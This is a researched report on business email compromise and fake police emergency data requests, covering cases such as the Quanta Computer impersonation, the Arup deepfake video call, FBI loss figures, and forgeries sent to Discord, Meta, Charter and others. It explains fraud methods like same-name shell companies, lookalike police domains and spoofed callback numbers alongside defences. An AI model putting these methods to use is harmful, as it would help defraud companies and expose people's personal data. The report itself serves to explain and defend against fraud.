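The builder has lost $210,000 and may still have to pay for the steel. If it does, it will have spent $450,000 on steel worth $240,000. Who bears the loss can depend on who was careless. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one American car dealer had paid more than $700,000 for 20 vehicles to a hacker who was using the other dealer's email account. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. A supplier with a weak password may therefore have to share the loss with a customer who didn't phone to check the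 payment instructions.

### A second Quanta Computer

Google and Facebook fell for a version of this fraud. *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud* (Dissent, 2019), which summarises the indictment and the US Justice Department's statement, reports that from 2013 to 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, used a company he had registered in Latvia under the same name as one of their suppliers. The supplier was Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that sold servers to both companies. Rimasauskas and accomplices whom prosecutors did not name sent emails in Quanta's name and had the companies pay into accounts he controlled. The Quint reports that these accounts were in Latvia and Cyprus.

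The indictment also describes forged invoices, contracts, letters and corporate stamps, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reported. According to the Justice Department, some of these documents were meant for the banks. They appeared to be signed by the victims' own executives and explained why such large sums were arriving. The scheme therefore had to convince Google and Facebook that they were paying Quanta, and convince the banks that Google and Facebook had agreed to pay the Latvian company.

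When Lithuania's top court ordered Rimasauskas's extradition, it put the losses at $23 million for Google and $99 million for Facebook, according to Fortune (2017). (The Quint gives $98 million for Facebook, and US prosecutors said only that the total exceeded $100 million.) His lawyer had initially said that Rimasauskas bought the Latvian company to develop a business (Fortune, 2017). Rimasauskas pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in March 2019 and received a five-year prison sentence that December. The court also ordered him to forfeit nearly $50 million and pay more than $26 million in restitution, according to SecurityWeek.

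Facebook told Fortune (2017) that it had recovered most of its money soon after the incident, and Google said it had detected the fraud and recouped its funds. The restitution order suggests that some of the money was still missing.

Registering a company called Quanta Computer was clever because it removed one of the usual signs of fraud: the name on the account matched the name on the invoice. The country was wrong, but large manufacturers have foreign subsidiaries, and a clerk could easily have assumed this was one. To detect the fraud, someone at Google or Facebook would probably have had to telephone the Quanta they already knew. Both companies' technical skill was little help because the weak point was the procedure for changing where a supplier's money goes.

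### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected fraud but stopped worrying after joining a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

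The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the firm. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim and said the fraudsters had not compromised its systems.

Police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings, and said the figures on screen gave instructions without really conversing. If so, an unexpected question might have ended the deception. But an employee who joins a meeting with the chief financial officer usually expects to listen, and a request for secrecy discourages them from talking to colleagues who might have doubts.

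Unlike many victims, the employee looked for better evidence than an email, but the fraudsters supplied the call as well. Although the call looked like an independent check, only the later contact with head office was one. The other faces on the call probably also helped persuade the employee. Milgram's participants obeyed least when somebody else in the room refused, and the fraudsters controlled everyone else on this call who could have objected.

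Arup's loss was unusually large, and the public account, which comes from the police and the company, has not been tested at trial. Even so, the case makes it hard to keep treating a familiar face on a screen as proof of identity. Criminals have also used synthetic voices to pose as government officials.

### What the FBI counts

The totals below come from the FBI's 2019 report, *2022 Internet Crime Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The 2019 loss is the FBI's estimate of $1.77 billion, as reported in Sheridan's (2020) article *FBI* for the trade publication Dark Reading. The averages are simple division.

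| Year | BEC complaints | Reported loss | Average per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.77 billion | $74,000 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

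Complaints were only 4% higher in 2025 than in 2019, but losses were 72% higher. Nearly all the growth in losses therefore came from larger losses per complaint, and most of that increase happened by 2021. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the period, which accounts for well under half of the increase. Losses per complaint may also have grown because criminals moved from gift cards and salaries towards supplier invoices and house purchases, where a single payment is much larger, though the totals alone can't confirm this.

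Business email compromise caused the second-largest losses of any crime type in 2025, after investment fraud. It accounted for about 2.5% of complaints but 15% of losses.

These figures leave out many cases. The FBI considered its 2023 totals conservative because only a small percentage of victims report to law enforcement, according to Security Affairs' *2023 FBI Internet Crime Report reported cybercrime losses reached $12.5 billion*. A company that has paid a thief has reasons to keep quiet, especially if it recovered the money or fears what its customers will think. Most complaints come from Americans, so fraud against companies elsewhere is mostly missing.

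The FBI's much larger figure of $55.5 billion for October 2013 to December 2023 covers 305,033 incidents worldwide and draws on police reports and banks' filings as well as victims' complaints. Those complaints account for about $21.7 billion of losses over the same period. The gap does not measure under-reporting, because the FBI calls these "exposed" losses, a term it has used for money that criminals tried to take as well as money they got, and companies' actual losses over the decade are unknown.

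Each complaint also has only one crime type. If a couple wire their deposit to a fake lawyer, their complaint might appear under BEC or under real estate fraud, depending on how they or an analyst classify it. Losses are recorded in dollars, so a company that emails its employees' tax forms to an impostor may add to the number of complaints without adding to the total loss.

The figures for AI are even less reliable. In 2025 the FBI counted 135 BEC complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the BEC total. The count depends on victims knowing or guessing that AI was involved, and someone who pays a forged invoice can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the covering email. One loss the size of Arup's would also equal most of that $30.3 million, so a rise or fall next year could reflect a single case.

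### Email authentication, callbacks and second approvals

Three standards help a mail system decide whether a message really came from the domain in its address. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving system checks the sending server against that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a private key to add a digital signature to each message, and the receiving system verifies the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published.

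An email carries several domain names, and SPF and DKIM may test one the reader doesn't see. A fraudster could therefore pass both tests with their own domain while displaying the supplier's address. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), a message passes only if a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible address. The domain's owner can ask other mail systems to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but some owners ask only for reports, so forgeries can still reach the inbox.

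All three tests would have passed the thief's message about the steel, because it came from the supplier's real mailbox through the supplier's real server. Lookalike domains can pass them too. The tests can stop direct forgeries of the supplier's address, and Google said in 2024 that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% after it began requiring authentication from bulk senders. But most of those messages had nothing to do with payment fraud, and there has been no similar fall in BEC losses. The FBI observed in its 2022 report that the fraud had kept evolving as companies adopted preventive measures.

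**Calling back.** The FBI advises companies to confirm payments by calling a verified number, never one that appears in the email. In the steel example, the clerk should take the number from the original contract, since the "corrected" invoice could easily include a new telephone number as well as the new account number. If the clerk accepts a thief's emailed change to the supplier's telephone number in May, a call to the number on file in June will reach the thief.

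The FBI also reports that some victims said they had confirmed bank details by calling a title company or estate agent on a known number, and later learned that criminals had "spoofed" the number. Ordinary spoofing doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so perhaps some of these victims had actually answered a call, had found the "known" number in an earlier false message, or had called a line the criminals had taken over. The FBI does not explain how this happened. It concluded that companies should add multi-factor authentication. A company could also ask for something a stranger on the line would not know, such as the amount and date of the last payment.

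Dual approval, in which two employees must agree to a payment, is a good defence against a dishonest clerk. How well it protects against a deceived clerk depends on what the second approver looks at. Suppose a clerk and a manager each miss one fake invoice in five. If their mistakes are independent, one fake in 25 gets past both. If the manager only opens the attachment that the clerk has already accepted, whatever fooled the clerk will probably fool the manager, and the figure stays near one in five. The company would do better to give the manager a separate check, such as comparing the bank account with the one used for the last three payments to that supplier, or telephoning to confirm the request.

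When someone sets up a transfer, their bank can ask the receiving bank whether the name and account number match, and warn the payer if they don't. Britain's largest banks introduced this service, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and the European Union has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar one since October 2025. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a bank that receives a wire transfer rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number identify different people.

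A name check would probably have caught the steel payment, because the thief was using someone else's personal account, but it would not have caught the payments to the Latvian Quanta Computer. It also produces false alarms when a supplier trades under one name and banks under another, and a clerk who sees many of them will learn to click past them. A fraudster can prepare the clerk for the warning by mentioning in the email that a parent company now collects payments.

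Good measurements of how much any of these defences reduces BEC losses are hard to find. Companies adopt several at once and rarely publish their failures, and a fraud that a clerk stops with a telephone call may never be recorded. The case for the callback rests mainly on logic and low cost. A thief in a stolen mailbox usually does not control the owner's telephone, and a call costs little compared with a $240,000 payment.

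### Recalling money and recalling data

If every check fails, the payer can still ask for the money back. The payer's bank sends a recall request to the receiving bank, often with a promise to cover its costs if the account holder later sues. Since 2018 the IC3 has had a Recovery Asset Team that contacts receiving banks and asks them to freeze the money. If the thief has already moved it, the team can pursue it to the next account, and for transfers abroad it works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police. (A bank that freezes an account at the request of the police has to be sure that the police are asking, so this remedy has an impersonation problem of its own.)

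The team reported recovering 79% of $384 million in 1,307 cases in 2019, and freezing 73% of $591 million in 2,838 business email compromise cases in 2022. It froze $538 million in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Online fraud cost Americans $12.5bn last year*. In 2025 it froze 58% of the money at stake in 3,900 cases, or $679 million of $1.16 billion.

The figures behind this apparent steady decline cover different cases. The 2022 figure covers BEC payments between American accounts, while the 2025 figure includes international transfers and other kinds of fraud. The FBI says that thieves who take over a victim's bank account may make 50 or more transfers to different banks at once, which must be much harder to trace than a single wire. Frozen money is not always returned to the victim, since other victims may have a claim to it.

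These percentages also apply only to the cases the team took up, which in 2022 were about 13% of BEC complaints. The $433 million it froze that year equaled only 16% of reported BEC losses. A typical victim should expect much less than a 73% chance of getting the money back.

Speed and luck both make a large difference in recovering the money. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. The real lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank, but when the Recovery Asset Team asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account. In spring 2025 a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to an account the team already knew from a fraud in Missouri the month before. The receiving bank had frozen the account, so it asked the city's bank whether the new payment was genuine, and the city's bank recalled it.

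Receiving banks can also catch a thief at the counter. In 2019 a bank employee in Florida asked a man for documents supporting a $138,000 wire he was trying to withdraw. He had none, and the police arrested him. Rimasauskas's forged contracts were presumably meant to satisfy that sort of request.

Recall works because money in a bank is an entry in a ledger. At any moment the $240,000 for the steel is in particular accounts, and moving it requires a bank that can refuse the transfer, record it and name the next bank in the chain. The thief and the builder cannot both have the money at once. Banks have less control over cash and cryptocurrency, which is one reason thieves convert the money quickly.

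Stolen data is harder to recover than a stolen payment. A finance department that discovers its mistake within an hour has a fair chance of stopping the payment. An employer that emails its staff's tax forms to a false chief executive is already too late by then, because the thief may have copied or sold the forms and no bank can freeze the copies. A court can order the thief to delete the file, if anyone can find the thief, but no record tracks the copies, so nobody can confirm that the last one is gone. The employer can only warn its staff, who can replace some of what they have lost, such as a bank account number, but not a date of birth.

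## The discovery of fake emergency data requests, 2021 to 2022

By early 2021, criminals, some of them teenagers, were using police email accounts to request personal data from technology and telephone companies. They claimed that somebody's life was in danger and asked for a user's name, address or telephone number without a court order. The companies often agreed, because American law allows them to share such data with the police in an emergency.

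### What American law requires and what it permits

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars companies that offer email, messaging or telephone service to the public from knowingly giving the contents of stored messages to anyone, or other customer records to a governmental entity, unless an exception applies. Section 2703, in the official text on govinfo, lists the legal process that authorities need to compel disclosure, which is generally stricter for more revealing data.

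| Data | What compels the company to disclose it |
| --- | --- |
| Contents of a message in storage for 180 days or less | A search warrant |
| Other records, such as whom a customer has emailed | A warrant, or a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Name, address, call and login records, internet address, means of payment | A subpoena |

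A subpoena is much easier to get than a warrant. Some agencies can issue subpoenas on their own authority, and prosecutors usually issue grand jury subpoenas, so the police can often learn who owns an account without asking a judge.

Section 2702(b)(8) contains the emergency exception for the contents of messages, and section 2702(c)(4) contains the one for other records. Both require the good-faith belief, described earlier, that there is a danger of death or serious injury. Both allow disclosure with the word "may", so an officer who sends an emergency data request is asking the company for voluntary help.

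Congress created these exceptions in 2001. For customer records, a company originally had to "reasonably" believe that someone was in "immediate" danger. Since 2006 a good-faith belief has been enough, and the danger no longer has to be immediate, although it must still require disclosure without delay.

These exceptions cover only American authorities, because the Act counts only federal, state and local bodies as governmental entities. A separate exception lets companies give customer records, but not the contents of messages, to anyone who is not a governmental entity. The Act therefore left companies largely free to decide whether to give a user's address to a police officer in Dhaka or Buenos Aires.

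A customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure and recover at least $1,000, plus punitive damages if the violation was wilful. But section 2703(e) bars lawsuits over disclosures that the Act authorises, and good-faith reliance on that authority is a complete defence to any civil or criminal action, according to Justia's *§2707. Civil action* (2019). A company is well protected if it accepts the officer's word in good faith, and it breaks no duty under the Act if it declines. With so little legal pressure either way, the fear of contributing to someone's death probably influences its decision more than the law does.

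### A genuine request and its counterfeit

*Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C* (Elrod, 2017), a federal appeals court opinion, describes an emergency request from a real officer in unusual detail. At about 6:30 one morning in August 2014, a couple in West Monroe, Louisiana, found their house on fire and put it out. They told the police that they suspected Matthew Alexander, a former employee of the husband's company.

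At three that afternoon a sheriff's detective contacted the Verizon team that handles police requests. He told an employee that he needed to know where the suspect had been that day, but not where the suspect was now. She said the case met Verizon's guidelines and that she would fax him a form. On the form he ticked "yes" to a question about danger of death or serious injury, wrote that someone had set the house on fire with victims inside, gave his title and badge number, and certified that the information was true. By about 4:15 Verizon had sent him the suspect's location information and call and text records, without their contents, going back to three days before the fire.

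Alexander sued Verizon for $5 million, arguing that a completed form was not enough and that the company should have questioned the supposed emergency. The court ruled for Verizon. It judged good faith by whether the company had behaved reasonably, and held that Verizon "was not required to verify" what the detective had certified. The judges worried that the threat of lawsuits would make companies less willing to help in real emergencies.

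Suppose a thief had controlled a detective's email account, and the company handled emergency requests by email, as many did. There would have been no fire, frightened couple or investigation, but Verizon did not see any of those in the genuine case either. A company's part begins when it receives a message from a police address, and here the thief would send that message instead of the officer. The thief could describe a danger, complete the form, give a real officer's name and sign the certification. The company would then send the records to the same mailbox, where the thief could read them.

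Some of the forgeries carried the signatures of real or fictional officers, according to *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a Bloomberg report that ran in Claims Journal. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the hackers had found genuine requests in the stolen police email accounts they sent the forgeries from, and had used them as templates.

The Louisiana detective was real, so the ruling does not settle whether a company has the same protection after an impostor deceives it. The emergency exception covers disclosure to a governmental entity, not to an impostor, but a court might still accept that the company relied on the exception in good faith. The question may hardly arise under this Act for an address or telephone number, because the Act bans companies from sharing such records only with governments. A company that gives a user's address to a criminal posing as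 a police officer may therefore not have broken the Act, which is the main American law on the subject.

### What a reviewer could see

An article published on 29 March by KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, brought fake emergency data requests to wide attention. According to the article, the United States alone has about 18,000 police organisations. If only one in a thousand had a compromised account, criminals would have 18 American police addresses to choose from, and they could use foreign ones too. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs that there was no validated master list of authorised requesters, and that any such list would change constantly.

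A reviewer at a technology company might have to judge a request from a police department she had never dealt with, with no telephone number on file and no earlier request to compare. She could look up the department's public number, but whoever answered at night might not know whether a detective had sent the request. Companies also received requests through various email addresses and portals, with different rules in each country.

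Many companies checked whether a request came from a real police domain, which falsely reassured them because these requests did. According to one of Krebs's sources, some hackers broke into an agency's systems and created new email accounts. These accounts had no rightful owner who might notice strange messages in the sent folder.

Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that the FBI would have to vouch for every state and local police force, but doubted that it could vet a small department's request in real time. In November 2021 hackers exploited a coding error in one of the FBI's own portals and sent a false alert to thousands of police organisations from a genuine fbi.gov address.

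The number of requests also made it hard for companies to be suspicious of them. Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020 and supplied data in response to 93% of them, Claims Journal reported. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021, or about 120 a day, and supplied some data for 77%. Nobody has published the share that were fake. If it was one in a hundred, a screening rule that caught every fake but also rejected one genuine request in ten would stop about one fake a day at Meta and turn away about 12 genuine requests, some of which might concern a person who was about to die.

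### Discord, Apple and Meta

The fake request that Krebs documented most fully went to Discord, a chat service, in early 2022. It asked for the internet addresses used by accounts linked to the telephone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord complied. It told Krebs it had verified that the request came from a genuine police account, and learned only later that someone had compromised the account. Discord's check worked as designed but, like the domain tests in the Revolut case, did not detect that an impostor had sent the request.

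Krebs learned of the request from the administrator of Doxbin, a website where people publish others' private details to harass them. The administrator, known as KT, also claimed that Discord answered emergency requests within 30 minutes to an hour. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) later identified him as the person prosecutors described as the leader of a group that extorted people with stolen data. He knew the trade first-hand but had reasons to exaggerate its success, so Discord's confirmation is much better evidence than his claims.

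A day after Krebs's article, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had also given data to hackers in mid-2021, including users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Its sources were three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Meta said it blocked known compromised accounts and had worked with law enforcement over suspected fraudulent requests "in this case", but did not say how much data it had handed over. Apple pointed to its guidelines, which said it might contact a requester's supervisor to confirm an emergency. The guidelines did not commit Apple to this check, which would be easiest to skip when a request seemed urgent.

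Bloomberg's sources said the campaign had begun by January 2021 and targeted many technology companies. They linked some of the forgeries to a group called the Recursion Team. Krebs reported that its founder was a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom, who advertised an Argentine government email account for $150 in March 2021. The following month, the same seller offered to obtain data from Apple, Snapchat and other services for $100 to $250 a request. According to KT, police had arrested this teenager several times for fake requests, and the teenager made more after each release.

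Another founding member of the Recursion Team went on to lead Lapsus$, according to security researchers cited by Krebs. Lapsus$ was the extortion group that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and other large companies in early 2022. The connection gave the story much of its impact, but it mainly shows that the same people moved between groups. Microsoft said Lapsus$ got into companies by bribing employees, deceiving people over the phone and stealing phone numbers, and the passages Krebs quoted did not mention emergency requests. Members may have used the requests chiefly against individuals, including one another. KT said the leader of Lapsus$ had planned to use them against him.

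In April 2022 Bloomberg reported that Google, Snap and Twitter had also complied with fake requests, in a story BusinessWorld carried as *Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data*. Google said it had uncovered a fraudulent request in 2021, identified a person who appeared to be responsible and told the police. No company gave a total for fake requests, and one would have been hard to trust because companies can count only those they have discovered.

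### What the criminals did with the data

The attackers in these cases often knew the users only by an online name. The company's records connected that name to a real name, telephone number and address, so the disclosures mattered even though much of this information is available elsewhere for many people.

At first Bloomberg's sources thought the criminals mainly wanted the data for financial fraud, because it could help them get past the security on a victim's accounts. A month later, four federal law enforcement officials and two industry investigators said attackers had used the data to break into the accounts of women and minors, or to befriend them, and then pressed them for sexual images. They threatened to send the images to relatives and schools if the victims refused further demands. In a few cases they pressured victims to injure themselves. The officials did not know how often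 this had happened, though they believed the method was spreading.

Some attackers, including the Recursion Team, retaliated by "swatting" a victim, which means reporting an invented bomb threat or hostage situation so that armed police go to the victim's address. Swatting and fake emergency data requests both rely on an organisation that would rather respond to a false alarm than miss a real one. A criminal could use a fake request to get a victim's address from a company, then make a false report to send the police there.

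### The intrusion into a police portal

The best-documented cases come from an American prosecution of two members of ViLE, a group that collected people's private details and charged them to keep the details off a public website. In March 2023, a federal agent named Getz accused Nicholas Ceraolo, a 25-year-old from New York, of using a Bangladeshi police official's email account to deceive American companies. Getz's sworn statement, *Affidavit and Complaint in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, described four attempts in 2022. An associate made the last one at Ceraolo's request.

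| Date | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 February | The Bangladeshi account asks a social media platform for a user's telephone number, email address and internet address, alleging child extortion, blackmail and threats to officials | The platform sends all three the same day |
| 13 March | The same account asks an online game company for a user's internet address and messages, alleging bomb threats and child pornography | The company refuses and later publicises the attempt |
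| 15 March | The same account asks to buy facial recognition software that is not on sale to the public | The company refuses |
| May | An email from a fake American police domain, with a forged subpoena, asks a supplier of the game company for its account details | The supplier asks for more information and does not provide the details |

Three of the four companies refused, so the method was far from certain to work. (An agent seeking an arrest warrant needs to describe only enough conduct to justify it, so the affidavit may omit other attempts, and these four are weak evidence of the overall success rate.) The platform that complied might have caught the fraud by considering the request on its merits. According to the affidavit's summary, the sender accused the user of serious crimes but did not clearly describe anyone whom the data could save. The supplier asked for more information,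 which took little effort and was apparently enough to stop the attempt.

On 7 May 2022 another member of ViLE, 19-year-old Sagar Steven Singh of Rhode Island, used a police officer's stolen username and password to log in to a federal portal for sharing intelligence with state and local police. Five days later KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was investigating an intrusion into a portal connected to 16 federal law enforcement databases. According to Gizmodo, the login page the hackers apparently used did not require a second proof of identity.

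Singh probably reached fewer databases than the figure of 16 suggests. Server records showed that he opened guides to the portal and databases of drug seizures, but links to some other DEA databases required separate credentials, which he lacked. These extra logins limited the damage from the stolen password. Singh gave the password to Ceraolo the next day, and Ceraolo shared it with others and discussed how to copy the portal's data in bulk.

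On 9 May Singh sent a friend screenshots of messages in which he was extorting a victim. He had sent the victim their own social security number, driving licence number and home address. He threatened the victim's parents, demanded the passwords to the victim's Instagram accounts, and claimed that the portal let him request information on anyone in the United States. He eventually told the victim to sell the accounts and send him the money. True or not, the claim about the portal made the threat more frightening, because the victim could not check how much government information Singh could see.

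The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced in 2024 that Ceraolo and Singh had pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit computer intrusion and to aggravated identity theft. The pleas did not cover the separate wire fraud charge over Ceraolo's fake requests, so the account of the four attempts still comes mostly from the agent's affidavit. In 2025 a judge sentenced Ceraolo to 25 months in prison and Singh to 27, according to the office's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*.

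### The dispute over the emergency route

Few people who commented on these cases wanted companies to stop answering emergency requests. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said police used them every day in life-threatening emergencies. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B said she had lost count of how many times company employees had "quietly saved lives" because the law let them respond quickly. Senator Ron Wyden, who had already proposed digital signatures for court orders, told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that nobody wanted companies to refuse legitimate requests when someone's safety was at stake.

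The emergency route is easiest to justify when someone is missing or suicidal. If someone posts a farewell message under an online name, the police may need an internet address to learn which house to visit, and taking an hour to find a judge could be too slow. There may also be no crime to investigate, which makes it harder to get an order that must be relevant to a criminal investigation.

Slow disclosure held up the search in at least one case. In June 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop's car park in Kansas. Her mobile phone company took about four days to release the phone's location, and searchers then found her body within an hour. Faster disclosure might not have saved her, since her killer may have killed her soon after the abduction, but her parents later campaigned for state laws requiring phone companies to release location data in emergencies, which federal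 law permits but does not require.

There is little evidence on how many lives emergency requests have saved. Stamos and Nixon knew the field well but gave no figures. The Act requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on the accounts about which the Justice Department has received emergency disclosures. It does not require similar reports from state and local police, or a count of how many disclosures helped anyone. Apple and Meta granted thousands of requests, which shows that police rely on them, but some may only have spared police paperwork.

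Alexander's case gives critics some evidence that this happens. By the time the detective contacted Verizon, the fire had been out for hours, and he was not seeking the suspect's current location. Verizon relied on the form and treated the request as an emergency, but a state judge later excluded the phone records from the criminal case because no emergency had justified getting them without a warrant. Alexander also argued on appeal that the emergency exception was unconstitutionally broad, but the court declined to consider the point because he had not raised it earlier.

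Requiring a court order would mean that a judge had to question the police's request, and a local judge may know which detectives work nearby. Judges can already approve some warrants by telephone, so this need not take days. But criminals had also forged subpoenas and judges' signatures, and unless companies had a reliable way to verify court orders, impostors would forge those instead. Always requiring a judge would also make it harder for police to get basic subscriber details in an emergency than in an ordinary investigation, where a subpoena is enough.

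Another possibility is to let the company disclose the data at once but require the police to justify the request to a court soon afterwards. American wiretap law lets officials start listening in some emergencies, but they must apply for an order within 48 hours. A similar rule for customer data would expose weak requests from real officers, like the one in Louisiana. It could also expose impostors, because a company that received no court filing after two days would know to call the police department. The thief would have had the victim's address for two days by then, but the company could still warn the victim and block the account before the thief used it again.

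## The trade in stolen police accounts, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 a criminal who wanted to send a fake emergency data request could buy a stolen police email account instead of breaking into one, pay someone else to send the request, or take lessons in how to do it. Much of the public evidence about this trade comes from sellers' advertisements, which don't reliably show how often the requests succeed. The evidence is better where a company or a police force has confirmed what happened.

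### The FBI's list

On 4 November 2024 the FBI warned American companies that criminals were probably gaining access to US and foreign government email accounts and using them to request customers' data. It gave six examples.

| Date | What the FBI described |
| --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Someone says he teaches people to write and submit their own emergency requests, for $100 |
| October 2023 | A forum user says a government email account lets its holder "become" a police officer |
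| December 2023 | Criminals send requests warning that someone will suffer greatly or die unless the company answers |
| March 2024 | A forum user claims to "own" government email accounts from more than 25 countries |
| March 2024 | Someone posts photographs of a fake request to PayPal, which PayPal had refused |
| August 2024 | A seller offers government email accounts, some of them American, with coaching and real stolen subpoenas |

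Four of the six are advertisements or boasts. The FBI said the growing number of such posts had led to more fake requests, but it did not say how many requests there were or how many succeeded. Some sellers may have had nothing to sell and been defrauding their customers.

The forum user of October 2023 also suggested using the data from fake requests to attack government bodies with deceptive emails or malware. If that worked, the trade could sustain itself, because personal data obtained through one stolen police account would help thieves steal the next.

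PayPal's refusal is the only one of the six examples with a named company and a known result. According to PayPal, the criminal cited a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country ask another to gather evidence for it. The request concerned a supposed investigation into child trafficking and included a case number and a legal code for verification.

Treaty requests normally go from one government to another, which then obtains any order the company needs. This one apparently went straight to PayPal, which would have been odd whatever the documents said. The FBI did not explain why PayPal refused, so it is unclear whether the route revealed the forgery. The case number would have helped only if PayPal had checked it with someone other than the sender.

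The person who posted the photographs seems to have thought this was an emergency data request. The FBI notes that many criminals use that term interchangeably with "subpoena" and "treaty request", though police distinguish between the three. An employee who knows the difference can notice when a sender has mixed them up.

### Prices and refunds

KrebsOnSecurity (2024) examined advertisements in which a seller called Pwnstar asked $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries, including Argentina, Bangladesh, Hungary, India, Kenya and Vietnam. In March 2024, a forum user cited by the FBI made almost the same claim about 25 countries, so the two reports may describe the same person.

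Pwnstar admitted that some requests would fail and offered a full refund when they did. He also let customers pay through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer receives the goods. Other sellers sold the login for a police mailbox and left the customer to forge any documents. One seller told buyers in an October 2024 advertisement that they would take on both the account and the liability.

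In 2021 the teenage founder of the Recursion Team had asked $100 to $250 for a request, so the advertised price had risen roughly tenfold in about three years. It may have risen because companies had become harder to fool. A seller who refunds failed attempts has to recover their cost from the successful ones. If each attempt costs him $300 in stolen accounts and time, he breaks even at $600 when half the attempts work and at $1,500 when one in five does. But wealthier customers would also push prices up, and nobody outside the trade knows how many buyers paid what Pwnstar asked.

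Stealing police accounts did not take great skill. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, founded Kodex, which screens police requests for technology firms. He said thieves mostly got the passwords through deceptive emails and malware. Over nine months, he had alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency more than a dozen times to hacked .gov addresses it did not know about. Some sellers also claimed to have Kodex accounts, and in 2025 Google found a fraudulent account in its own portal for police requests.

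Fake requests were also harder to spot because companies received so many genuine ones. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. It supplied records for about 90% of all police demands in that period.

### Charter and Amazon

In 2025 the legal requests team at Charter Communications, an American internet and telephone company, received an email that seemed to come from an officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida. Within minutes Charter sent back a New York gamer's name, home address, telephone numbers and email address. The sender belonged to a group that sold people's private details, according to Jacobs in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, a TechSpot article that summarises an investigation by Wired magazine.

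The group had registered the sheriff's web address with the ending .us instead of .org, rather than stealing a police account. An employee would have learned little from the ending, because American police agencies use .gov, .us, .org and .com. The group also used real officers' names and correct badge numbers, and faked the department's telephone number.

All of these details were public or easy to copy. Charter could have caught the fraud by comparing the address with one it had for the sheriff's office, or by calling the office on its published number. The company declined to comment, so it is unknown whether it tried either. The account of the disclosure comes from a member of the group who calls himself Exempt and from material that Wired reviewed. The sheriff's office did not dispute the impersonation and called it "definitely concerning".

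Exempt said similar tricks had worked on Apple, Amazon and the video platform Rumble. He supplied evidence that Apple had given the group a home address and telephone number from an iCloud account. Apple did not respond to Wired. An Amazon spokesman contradicted him, saying the company had noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor. The spokesman said Amazon had since added safeguards but would not describe them.

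Wired also heard a recording of an Amazon employee telephoning to confirm a request. If the recording is genuine and an impostor took the call, the employee had probably dialled a number that the group had supplied. Calling such a number is not an out-of-band check, though it may feel like one to the caller. The call might still have helped Amazon, because an impostor has to improvise answers on the telephone. The irregularities may have come up then, but Amazon hasn't said whether they did.

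Exempt claimed that his group had made as many as 500 requests and had earned more than $18,000 in August. He did not say how many of the requests succeeded. He also mentioned a fee of $1,200 for one job. At that rate, 500 paid jobs would have brought in $600,000, or almost three years of earnings at $18,000 a month. Either many of the requests failed or earned much less, the group had been working for a long time, or the figure of 500 is inflated. AppleInsider's *Hackers posed as law enforcement to gain private Apple account data* draws on the same Wired interview, so it doesn't corroborate his numbers.

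The group had also used stolen police accounts, including some on Kodex, until Kodex locked it out. Exempt said the group was also negotiating to rent an American sheriff's deputy's access in return for removing his private details, which had appeared online. If he agreed, the requests would come from a real officer using his own login, and an identity check would reveal nothing wrong.

Companies have made this easier by continuing to accept requests by email. SEARCH, an American non-profit that supports criminal justice agencies, lists the legal-response teams of more than 700 companies, and Kodex found that over 80% of those companies accepted emailed requests. Kodex sells an alternative to email, so it benefits from a high figure, but anyone with the list could check it.

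### Five months of requests to Revolut

The people who deceived Revolut sent their requests from a mailbox in PEC, Italy's certified email system, so they did not need a lookalike domain. PEC gives a message roughly the legal standing of a registered letter. It can guarantee only which mailbox sent the message, although CityNow's *Revolut, rubate informazioni dei clienti* (2026) says that it guarantees the sender's identity.

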